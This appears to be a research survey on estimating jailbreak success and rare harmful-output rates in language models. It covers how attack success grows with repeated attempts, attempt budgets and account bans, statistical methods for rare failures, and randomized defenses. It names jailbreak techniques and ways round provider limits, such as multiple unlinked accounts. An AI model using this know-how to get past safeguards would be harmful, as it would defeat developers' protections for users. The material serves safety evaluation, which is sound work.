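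Kazdan and colleagues also allocated attempts differently, always trying the goal with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Learning whether a goal has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt hardly helps to forecast ASR@1000, because an attacker will succeed almost at once in either case. In simulations, concentrating on hard goals helped most when there were many easy goals and a few very hard ones.

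### Attacks that change places

The best attack for one attempt may not be the best for a thousand. In the SABER experiments on GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM, which adds text written by a trained model to the request, and 15% for random text changes. Random changes took the lead at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The fitted *a* was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random changes, so there were far more requests on which ADV-LLM hardly ever worked.

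He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, found a similar reversal on Llama 3.1. With five calls to the target model per request, TAP, which uses another model to revise its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N did better, at 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. If a table gives ASR for only one budget, a tester with a different budget can therefore choose the wrong attack.

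### The goals that data say least about

These forecasts assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This assumption fails if the attacker learns from refusals, or if the developer patches the model or blocks the user partway through.

They also depend on the shape of the distribution near zero, where a small test provides almost no information. If an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of achieving a goal, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, so the goal usually looks the same as an impossible one. Within 10,000 attempts, however, the attacker will almost certainly achieve it. Using the fitted curve to fill this gap means assuming that the hardest goals continue the pattern of the easier ones.

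The SABER paper tested the beta assumption on its 12 combinations, and nine passed. The other three tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0 or 100%. If attacks can never succeed on a share π of goals, the ASR levels off at 1 − π, and the paper gives an extended formula for this case. But a finite test cannot show that a goal's success probability is exactly zero, so π also depends on an assumption about rates too low for the test to detect. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, the data that Kazdan and colleagues used could not resolve rates below about one in 10,000.

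A small group of hard goals can go unnoticed among a larger group of easier ones. Kazdan and colleagues describe a case where the share of goals that survive *N* attempts is the sum of two power laws, one that starts large but falls fast and another that starts small but falls slowly. Suppose the share is 0.9/*N* + 0.02/*N*^0.1. On logarithmic scales, extending a straight line through the values at one and ten attempts gives a forecast that 0.016% of goals will survive 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, fifty times as high.

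The error can also go the other way. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed. He attacked small open models with 400 harmful prompts, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. On two of the models, he tried 10,000 altered versions of each prompt. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of leveling off.

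Biroli replaces the beta distribution with a roughly log-normal one, in which the logarithms of the success probabilities follow a bell curve. It has fewer extremely hard goals than any power law. When he forecast 10,000 attempts from 100, the log-normal version's estimate of the surviving share was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta version on the two models. In a check on one of these models, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" verdicts. But the log-normal version also did better with a stricter judge, and people agreed with 79% of that judge's "harmful" verdicts.

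If the exponent rises with *N*, a power law fitted to a small test will predict too many survivors. SABER's remaining errors are also more often underestimates of the attacker's success than overestimates. Hughes and colleagues forecast success at 10,000 text attempts from 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. These results don't establish a log-normal law for large commercial models, which Biroli did not test, but they do mean that a developer should not treat a power-law forecast as conservative.

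Any forecast also depends on which requests were tested. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, and for most pairs of models the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests are therefore harder on almost every model, and a benchmark with few of them will make repeated attacks look more effective than they would on a benchmark with many.

### When the decline turns exponential

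A power law always leaves some goals standing, and ten times the effort removes only a fixed proportion of them. An exponential decline soon leaves practically none. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out when each occurs. The answer depends on *p*ₘᵢₙ, the lowest success probability that goals in the population can approach. If the share of goals close to this minimum follows a power law with exponent ν, then for large *N*

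1 − ASR@N ≈ *C* × *N*^(−ν) × (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ)ᴺ.

If some goals are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, *p*ₘᵢₙ is zero, so the last factor is 1 and only the power law remains. If attacks have some minimum chance of succeeding on even the safest goals, the last factor eventually dominates and the decline becomes exponential.

A small test can easily miss such a minimum. When *p*ₘᵢₙ is 0.1%, the last factor is still 90% after 100 attempts, so the curve looks almost like a pure power law. The factor falls to 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

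Halder and colleagues compared models with and without text that an attacker adds to the request to weaken refusals. They call this prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so this report calls it a jailbreak. Without the added text, the surviving share declined slowly, as a power law. With it, the decline became much faster for a small Llama model but stayed close to a power law for a stronger GPT model. They argue that the decline speeds up because a strong attack on a weak model gives even the safest prompts some chance of failing.

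Biroli suggests that such bends may arise simply because a benchmark has a finite number of goals. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest goal, the curve reflects only the probability that this goal resists every attempt, which falls exponentially. When he drew random subsets of his prompts, the bend came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly explain the unusually fast decline of Llama 3 8B's curve in the data from Hughes and colleagues. Attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard goals to slow the decline.

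The judge's false alarms can produce the same bend, because they add up over repeated attempts and give every goal some minimum chance of appearing to be achieved. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading every response their judge flagged.

An exponential bend on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about requests outside the benchmark. The explanation for the bend matters less for the goals in the benchmark, because an attacker with that many attempts can achieve them if the successes are real.

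### How many attempts does an attacker get?

Money seldom limits an attacker. Hughes and colleagues estimate that running the attack with *N* = 100 on GPT-4o costs $9, and it succeeded on half of the requests. Access to the model is often scarcer. Providers limit how fast users can query a model, look for abuse and suspend accounts, so He and colleagues count only calls to the target model.

Attacks differ greatly in how many calls to the target model they need. Across five target models, Best-of-N averaged 42.5 calls per request (with a maximum of 100) and succeeded on 81.3% of requests. ReNeLLM, which has another model rewrite the request before sending it, averaged 3.9 calls and succeeded on 98.7%. It also needed many calls to the attacker's own model, but the target's provider can't see or limit those. An automated judge produced these success rates, so they may be too high. Even so,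 a limit of ten attempts would seriously hinder Best-of-N but barely affect ReNeLLM.

Bans make *N* itself random. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%.

Without bans, a patient attacker would be nearly certain to succeed. With ten accounts that the provider doesn't link to each other, the chance of at least one success rises to 84%. The number of accounts then matters more than the number of prompts each may send, and how many accounts an attacker can obtain depends on how strictly the provider checks identities.

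Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore propose measuring effort in time instead of attempts. In their plan for a hypothetical developer, a red team (people hired to attack the system) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, because a real ban would interrupt the search. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then plots requests answered against hours spent and compares the curve with estimates of how long real attackers would be willing to keep trying. Those estimates come partly from expert judgment and may be the weakest part of the calculation, but choosing any *N* involves the same kind of assumption, left unstated.

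Success also depends on whether the attacker varies the prompt between tries. On GPT-4o, sending 500 randomly altered versions of each request succeeded for 56% of requests, about 22 times as many as sending the plain request 500 times. An ASR@500 for identical prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who varies the wording will succeed. Even prompts that have worked once often fail when repeated. Hughes and colleagues found that such text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. A developer who resends a reported jailbreak and gets a refusal has therefore learned little about whether it still works. If its success rate is 30%, five refusals in a row will happen 17% of the time.

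Extra attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. An attacker who plants an instruction to send an email can see whether the email arrives, but one who asks for a dangerous procedure may not know enough to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Suppose 1% of answers are correct, and the attacker accepts every correct answer and 4% of the wrong ones. The first answer the attacker accepts is then correct about 20% of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't improve those odds.

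Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit in programming, where a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass because the tests are incomplete, and this limits the accuracy of the final answer no matter how many programs the model writes. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For an attacker whose checks are also incomplete, ASR@10,000 overstates the danger, because it counts a goal as broken even if the attacker would have stopped at a wrong answer before reaching a correct one.

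## Can a failure rate be estimated when no failure has been seen?

A failure rate can be estimated when no failure has been seen if testers have more information than a list of passes. They may be able to measure how close each trial came to failing, or to make failures more common and then correct the estimate for that change. A count of zero failures alone gives only an upper bound, through the rule of three.

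Plain sampling takes many trials even when failures do turn up. In *n* independent trials, a failure with probability *p* occurs about *np* times, give or take √(*np*), so the estimated rate has a relative error of about 1/√(*np*). An error of 10% requires 100 failures and therefore 100/*p* trials, which is 100 million for a rate of one in a million. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion trials.

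Researchers have tried three approaches that require less computation: extrapolating from the most dangerous queries in a test, breaking a rare failure into a series of more common steps, and sampling from a different distribution in which failures are common. The methods differ in what they treat as random. Some draw random inputs and check only the model's top-scoring output, so they estimate how common bad inputs are. Others fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random responses to it are bad.

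### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries that the model has always refused may have elicitation probabilities of 0.1% and 0.000001%, but they look the same in a record of passes and failures.

Testers can often estimate a failure rate from the model's own token probabilities, even when they have seen no failure. The probability that a model writes a particular sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes anyway. Testers can therefore pick a harmful sentence and calculate how likely the model is to write it. Jones and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, using short sentences about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

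The forecast takes four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* queries drawn from one distribution.
2. Turn each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1/*m* of all queries score at least as high as the first, 2/*m* as high as the second, and so on. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
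4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume the scores behave this way, and the tails they measured were often, though not always, close to straight.

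Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the number of queries rises tenfold. If this straight-line trend continues, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should then produce the behavior about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the most dangerous of 1,000.

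Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The line fitted to the top ten scores came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. It underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. If the average error of 1.7 orders and the 72% within one order describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

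Another test in the same paper more closely resembles the situation of a team that has seen no failures. It used sets of queries with no elicitation probability above a threshold, set between 10% and 90%, to forecast how common queries above that threshold were in the whole distribution. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six, while forecasts from a bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

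The probability of one exact sentence understates the danger, because a model can phrase the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. However, a query with no failures in 100 responses has a measured probability of zero and no usable score, so this version, which does not use token probabilities, needs about ten queries that have each failed at least once before testers can extrapolate.

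### Splitting a rare event into common ones

A failure with a probability of one in a million can be the last of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. *Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies the results. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea in 1951, and it became a standard tool in particle simulation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks.

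The method needs a score *s* that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. For an image classifier, Webb and colleagues use the lead of the best wrong label over the right one, which is negative while the classifier is correct and reaches zero when it errs. With levels *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ = 0, the failure probability is

P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂, given *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ 0, given *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁).

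The testers draw, say, 1,000 randomly altered copies of an image and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first level, so one image in ten reaches it. The testers duplicate these 100 images until there are 1,000 again, then alter each one slightly many times, undoing any change that takes it below the level. A standard acceptance rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, keeps the images in their original relative proportions. This produces a new sample of images above the first level, and the testers again keep the top 100. They continue until the level reaches zero.

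Estimating a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 independent samples gives a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. For a product of six such independent estimates, the squared errors add up to 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Direct sampling would need 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or about 18.5 million, trials to reach the same relative error. Splitting uses 6,000 samples, though each takes several calls to the model because of the repeated alterations.

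In practice, copies resemble their parents, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent samples. A score that doesn't rise as prompts get closer to causing a failure is a more serious problem. For example, if a model fails only when a prompt contains an exact password, prompts that nearly contain it score no higher than any others. The procedure will discard them, and the estimate will leave out that failure entirely.

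If failure is impossible, the levels keep rising without ever reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and return zero. The zero means that the failure rate is probably below that minimum, and this conclusion is only as reliable as the sampling behind it.

Text is harder to alter slightly than an image. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) therefore make small changes to short lists of random numbers, which a fixed map turns into strings of tokens to use as prompts. The method needs only the model's responses, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations. They used it to find responses that were far too long and, on the open models, repetitive ones. But the estimated probabilities depend heavily on the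 map, so they present them as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often real users would see the problem.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a language model's activations, the list of numbers that represents the whole input just before the model scores the possible next tokens. They fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and start the splitting from samples of it. A failure occurs when a chosen token becomes the model's top choice, and the score is that token's lead over its best rival. Activations are easy to change by small amounts, so the search seldom gets stuck. However, the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, where accuracy matters most, and some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu tested the method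 only on models with one to four layers, and they warn against treating its estimates as certificates.

### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws from a distribution in which failures are frequent and gives each one less weight in return. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of an input or response *x* in normal use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is

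*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

Now choose another distribution *Q*, and multiply and divide each term by *Q*(*x*):

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The failure rate under *P* can be written as an average over samples from *Q*, so testers can estimate it by drawing *n* samples from *Q*, adding up *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) for those that fail, and dividing by *n*. If *Q* makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as it is under *P*, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* can produce every failure that *P* can.

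An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in nearly every run if *Q* rarely produces some of the failures. Suppose a model fails once in a million responses, and 20% of the failures are blunt and 80% are subtle. The testers' *Q* produces blunt failures half the time but subtle ones only once in ten million samples. A typical run of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 blunt failures, each with a weight of 4 in ten million, and no subtle ones. Its estimate will be about one in five million, a fifth of the true rate. About one run in 10,000 will include a subtle failure, whose weight of 8 raises the estimate to 0.8%, or 8,000 times the true rate. The average over all possible runs is exactly one in a million, but nearly every team would report a rate five times too low.

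The team would also be confident in it. Yang and colleagues show that the squared relative error is

(1 − *r*)/(*nr*) + χ²/(*nr*),

where *r* is the share of samples from *Q* that fail, and χ² measures how far *Q*'s mix of failures departs from the original mix. In the example, the first term alone implies an error of about 3%. The second makes the true error about 80 times the failure rate itself, but the team can't see this, because the samples that would reveal it are the ones it never drew.

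In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced this error on purpose. They tuned two existing methods of this type to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces highly toxic text. They then lowered the toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the old samples. The true failure rate at the lower threshold was about 2.9 in 10,000, but the estimates were 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000 because the methods had learned to produce the old failures and seldom produced the new ones.

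### Making the model fail more often

Much of the later work follows the setup that Wu and Hilton (2024) used in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed small models random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens whose probabilities, measured from 4.3 billion direct samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could make only 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to find many of these rare outputs.

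Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators used importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients (which show how changing each input token would affect the output) toward inputs more likely to trigger the token. A third recorded the activations from ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it is only valid if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no actual inputs that trigger the token. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the activation-based approach because it can still give a nonzero estimate when that happens.

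For a fixed prompt with random responses, the natural choice of *Q* is a less safe version of the same model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes one by weakening the model's refusals with a fixed pattern added to its activations. The weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences can build up into enormous weights in long responses. The paper's method can limit this by having the less safe version write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, which makes every later ratio 1.

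One study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once by greedy decoding. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. Importance sampling matched the rates from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

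However, the method estimates how often the judge flags a response. Angell and colleagues used a StrongREJECT judge, and most StrongREJECT flags that Schwinn and colleagues checked were false alarms. If the judge flags only one response in 10,000, such errors could easily produce all of the flags. Estimates for single prompts are also fragile, because rewording a request with no intent to attack could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

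Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful output to build and tune their unsafe version of the model, which is a problem if nobody has seen the failure. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model to raise a *surrogate*, a quantity that should increase as the failure gets more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate might be the probability that it writes a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't fail in only one way. The surrogate has to cover all the important ways of failing, since the penalty can't restore any that the surrogate leaves out.

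The tests of this method covered 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Most events were the appearance of a given token anywhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing time of direct sampling, including the time for retraining. In the 50-token case, getting within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time took about 1,100 samples from the retrained model, compared with 92 million for direct sampling.

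The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When the event was three given tokens appearing in any order, computing time fell by at most a factor of 11, and for the more common events of this kind, retraining took more computing time than it saved. A real failure, such as an agent deleting a database, can happen in far more ways than these events can.

### Splitting a response as the model writes it

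Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without changing the model. Their Weighted Ensemble method applies splitting to partial responses. It starts many responses to the same prompt, each with an equal weight, and pauses them every few tokens. At each pause, it groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then makes the groups about equal in size by copying responses in small groups that seem likely to fail and dropping some from large groups that seem harmless. Each group's total weight is divided equally among its responses. The estimated failure rate is the combined weight of the responses that failed.

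The estimate is right on average however the method forms the groups, but bad grouping can make the method less efficient than direct sampling. In one test, a small model had a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of continuing a story in a toxic way. Grouping by the model's activations early on and by a toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it 0.38 times as efficient, because it is hard to tell from a story's first few words how it will end.

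A twofold gain is modest, and the spread between runs was still larger than the rate itself. But the best version of the method returned zero in only about 3% of runs, while direct sampling with the same 14,336 samples would do so about 84% of the time. Because all the text comes from the original model, testers can also reuse it if they later change their definition of harmful. In the experiment with the lowered threshold, three of the four versions tested gave estimates within 3% of the wider event's rate.

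Liu and colleagues also tried harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. But for two of the three kinds of request in their main results, the failure rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough that direct sampling would find dozens of failures. These cases therefore hardly test a method for rare events.

| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries, and responses to each | Token probabilities, or many responses per query |
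| Webb and colleagues | Small changes to an input | The classifier's score for each label |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Responses only |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random inputs | Activations and output layer |
| Wu and Hilton | Random inputs | Gradients or activations |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Activations and token probabilities |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Weights, to retrain a copy |
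| Liu and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Ability to continue partial responses; activations for the best results |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can use only the method of Eshra and colleagues and the more resource-intensive version of Jones and colleagues' method. Most of these tools are therefore for developers or evaluators whom a developer has given unusual access.

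### Estimates of zero

An estimator that misses every failure returns zero, which looks like the best possible result. If the samples were drawn directly, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. It gives no such bound after importance sampling, because those samples came from another distribution and may have missed the failures entirely. A team can guard against this by using part of its sampling budget for direct samples and reporting their bound next to the estimate.

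Common measures of accuracy handle zeros badly. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, which seems excellent. Wu and Hilton wanted a measure that depends on the ratio of the true rate *p* to the estimate *q*, and chose the Itakura–Saito loss,

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The score is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate of zero gets an infinite score. To get finite scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates. Nobody would have those rates in practice, so the adjusted scores make methods that often return zero look better than they are.

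Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, their splitting method beat or tied the method that recombines activations. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombining method did better because it tends to overestimate. The two importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events.

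Yang and colleagues report how large an error, in orders of magnitude, 95% of runs stay within. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite reported error. This measure seems the better choice for safety work, where a developer will typically run the estimator once and act on the answer.

Scoring an estimate also requires knowing the true rate. Even 4.3 billion direct samples contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives the reference rate a relative error of about 48%. The reference rate for the toxic story comes from about 13 occurrences in a million samples, so its relative error is 28%, and the small differences in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report between methods mean little. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 samples per prompt, which is too few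 to confirm rates much below one in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues obtained much better reference values by choosing simple events. In each ordinary run, they added up the probabilities that the model gave the target token at each step until the token appeared. The average of these sums is exactly the chance that the token appears, and every run contributes to it, even if the token never appears. The reference values for their rarest single-token events were accurate to about 1%. There is no such shortcut for "the response is harmful", so the most convincing checks are on events that pose no safety concern.

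### One distribution at a time

All of these methods estimate a rate under a distribution that the testers have fixed. They support the first kind of claim, about one attack, when the prompt is fixed and the responses are random, and the second kind, about an average over attacks, when the inputs are random. Jones and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that attackers don't adapt to the model.

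A very low failure rate leaves some room for the distribution of inputs to change. If no input is more than 1,000 times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate can be at most 1,000 times as high, so a rate of one in a billion becomes at most one in a million. But an attacker who finds a working prompt and sends nothing else can make that prompt a billion times as common as it was in the test, which raises the limit on the failure rate to 100%.

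## Does randomizing a defense make it safer?

A randomized defense draws fresh random numbers each time it handles an input. It might add noise to an image before classifying it, or pick one of several classifiers at random. This can help against an attacker who gets a single try, but it can make the defense weaker against one who can keep trying, because only one attempt has to succeed. Randomness also makes the defense harder to test.

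### Why randomness might help

An attacker who knows a fixed classifier can adjust an input until it fools that classifier. If the classifier draws random noise only after the input arrives, the attacker has to find a change that works for most possible draws. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, provided the defender assumes attackers know the distribution it comes from. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output would not qualify, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

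Randomness also slows attacks that learn from a model's responses. Such an attack changes the input slightly and checks whether the output moved toward an error, which is hard to tell when the output also varies at random. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues identified randomized models as the most common kind on which such attacks failed.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested image classifiers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The defense rounded colors to fewer levels. When attackers knew the classifier but not the defense, the defended classifier labeled 31% of their altered photos correctly, and 68% when it added random noise before rounding. Noise without rounding did just as well. Adding noise lowered accuracy on ordinary photos from 69% to 63%.

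Attackers who knew everything about the three randomized defenses in the study beat all of them, though the randomness slowed them down. When there was no randomness, they needed fewer than 20 steps to raise the average probability of their chosen wrong label to 80%. Against the noisiest defense, they needed about 140 steps to reach 60%. A delay of that size matters only if the attacker has to work in real time.

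### Mixtures of classifiers

Suppose a small change to an image can fool classifier A, and a different small change can fool classifier B, but no single change fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always wins. If the defender tosses a coin for each input, any one change works only half the time. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, compare this to matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. They prove that

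risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average matching-penny gap.

Risk is the expected error rate under the best attack. The gap for an image is the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change to the image fools at once. In one example, no straight-line classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two of them by coin toss has a risk of 1/4. A mixture does not always beat its best member, because weaker members raise the average risk and the gap may be too small to offset the increase.

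Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had made the stronger claim that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better. Their mixture combines the classifier with a second one that is the best response to attacks on the first. Their proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize and incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomize and showed that approximate equilibria always exist, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.

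When the attacker faces no penalty, the advantage of randomizing depends on the number of classes. With two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that for any randomized classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well, though the defender may not know how to train it. With more than two classes, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

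The experimental evidence for mixtures has held up less well than the theory. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% robust accuracy for their mixture and 42% for a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag trained such mixtures and tested them with the type of attack that Pinot and colleagues had used. One mixture scored 61.1% and the single classifier 45.7%. A better attack cut the mixture's score to 40.7%. The mixture then scored below the single classifier with all five network designs and on all four image collections they tried. Their later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), studies when mixtures do help and proposes a new way to train them.

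### Which draw counts?

Unlike a deterministic classifier, a randomized one may mislabel the same altered image on some draws but not others, so testers have to define what counts as a successful attack. Sharad and colleagues do this with a game, as cryptographers do when they define the security of a cipher.

1. The attacker receives a set of natural images, a limit on the size of changes, and as much information about the defense as the threat model allows.
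2. The attacker may query the classifier on any input and see the label.
3. The attacker submits altered images. The classifier labels each one once, using fresh random numbers. The attacker scores a point if the label is the intended wrong one and the change is within the limit.
4. Only one altered version of each image counts. The success rate is the number of points divided by the number of submissions allowed.

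The last rule stops an attacker from raising their score with near-copies of one working image. It also means the game measures success on a single attempt, after any amount of practice. An altered image that fools the classifier on 10% of draws earns a tenth of a point on average, but an attacker who could submit it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

The game suits situations where a failed attempt exposes the attacker. It fits chatbots poorly, because an attacker who gets the harmful answer from a practice query has already succeeded.

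### Resending the same input

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who resends one input until it works. The paper calls this the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

Let *p* now be the probability that the randomized classifier labels an input *correctly*. If it uses fresh random numbers for each attempt, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. When *p* is 90%, that probability is 35% for ten attempts and 0.003% for a hundred. If the developer instead draws one random seed and uses it for every input, the classifier gives the same answer each time, and that answer has a 90% chance of being right however many times the attacker submits the input.

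This guarantee holds only on average over the seeds the developer might have drawn, although Lucas and colleagues present it as holding for every input. Fixing the seed makes some attacks fail every time and others succeed every time. With an unlucky seed, the fixed version always gets wrong an input that the randomized version would get right on 90% of attempts.

Many randomized defenses reduce the problem by voting. Randomized smoothing, whose guarantees the next section covers, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If there are two labels and each noisy copy gets the right one 60% of the time, a vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who submits the same input 100 times still has about an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. With 1,001 copies per vote, wrong answers are extremely rare.

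Lucas and colleagues tested smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the results into votes of different sizes, and calculated how often each vote would be wrong. The attacker only resent ordinary images, with no adversarial changes. At every vote size tested, including the 100 copies used in the original work on smoothing, repeated attempts lowered the randomized version's accuracy below that of the fixed version.

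Chatbots that sample their words have the same weakness, which is why Angell and colleagues got harmful responses to far more requests by sampling repeatedly than by greedy decoding.

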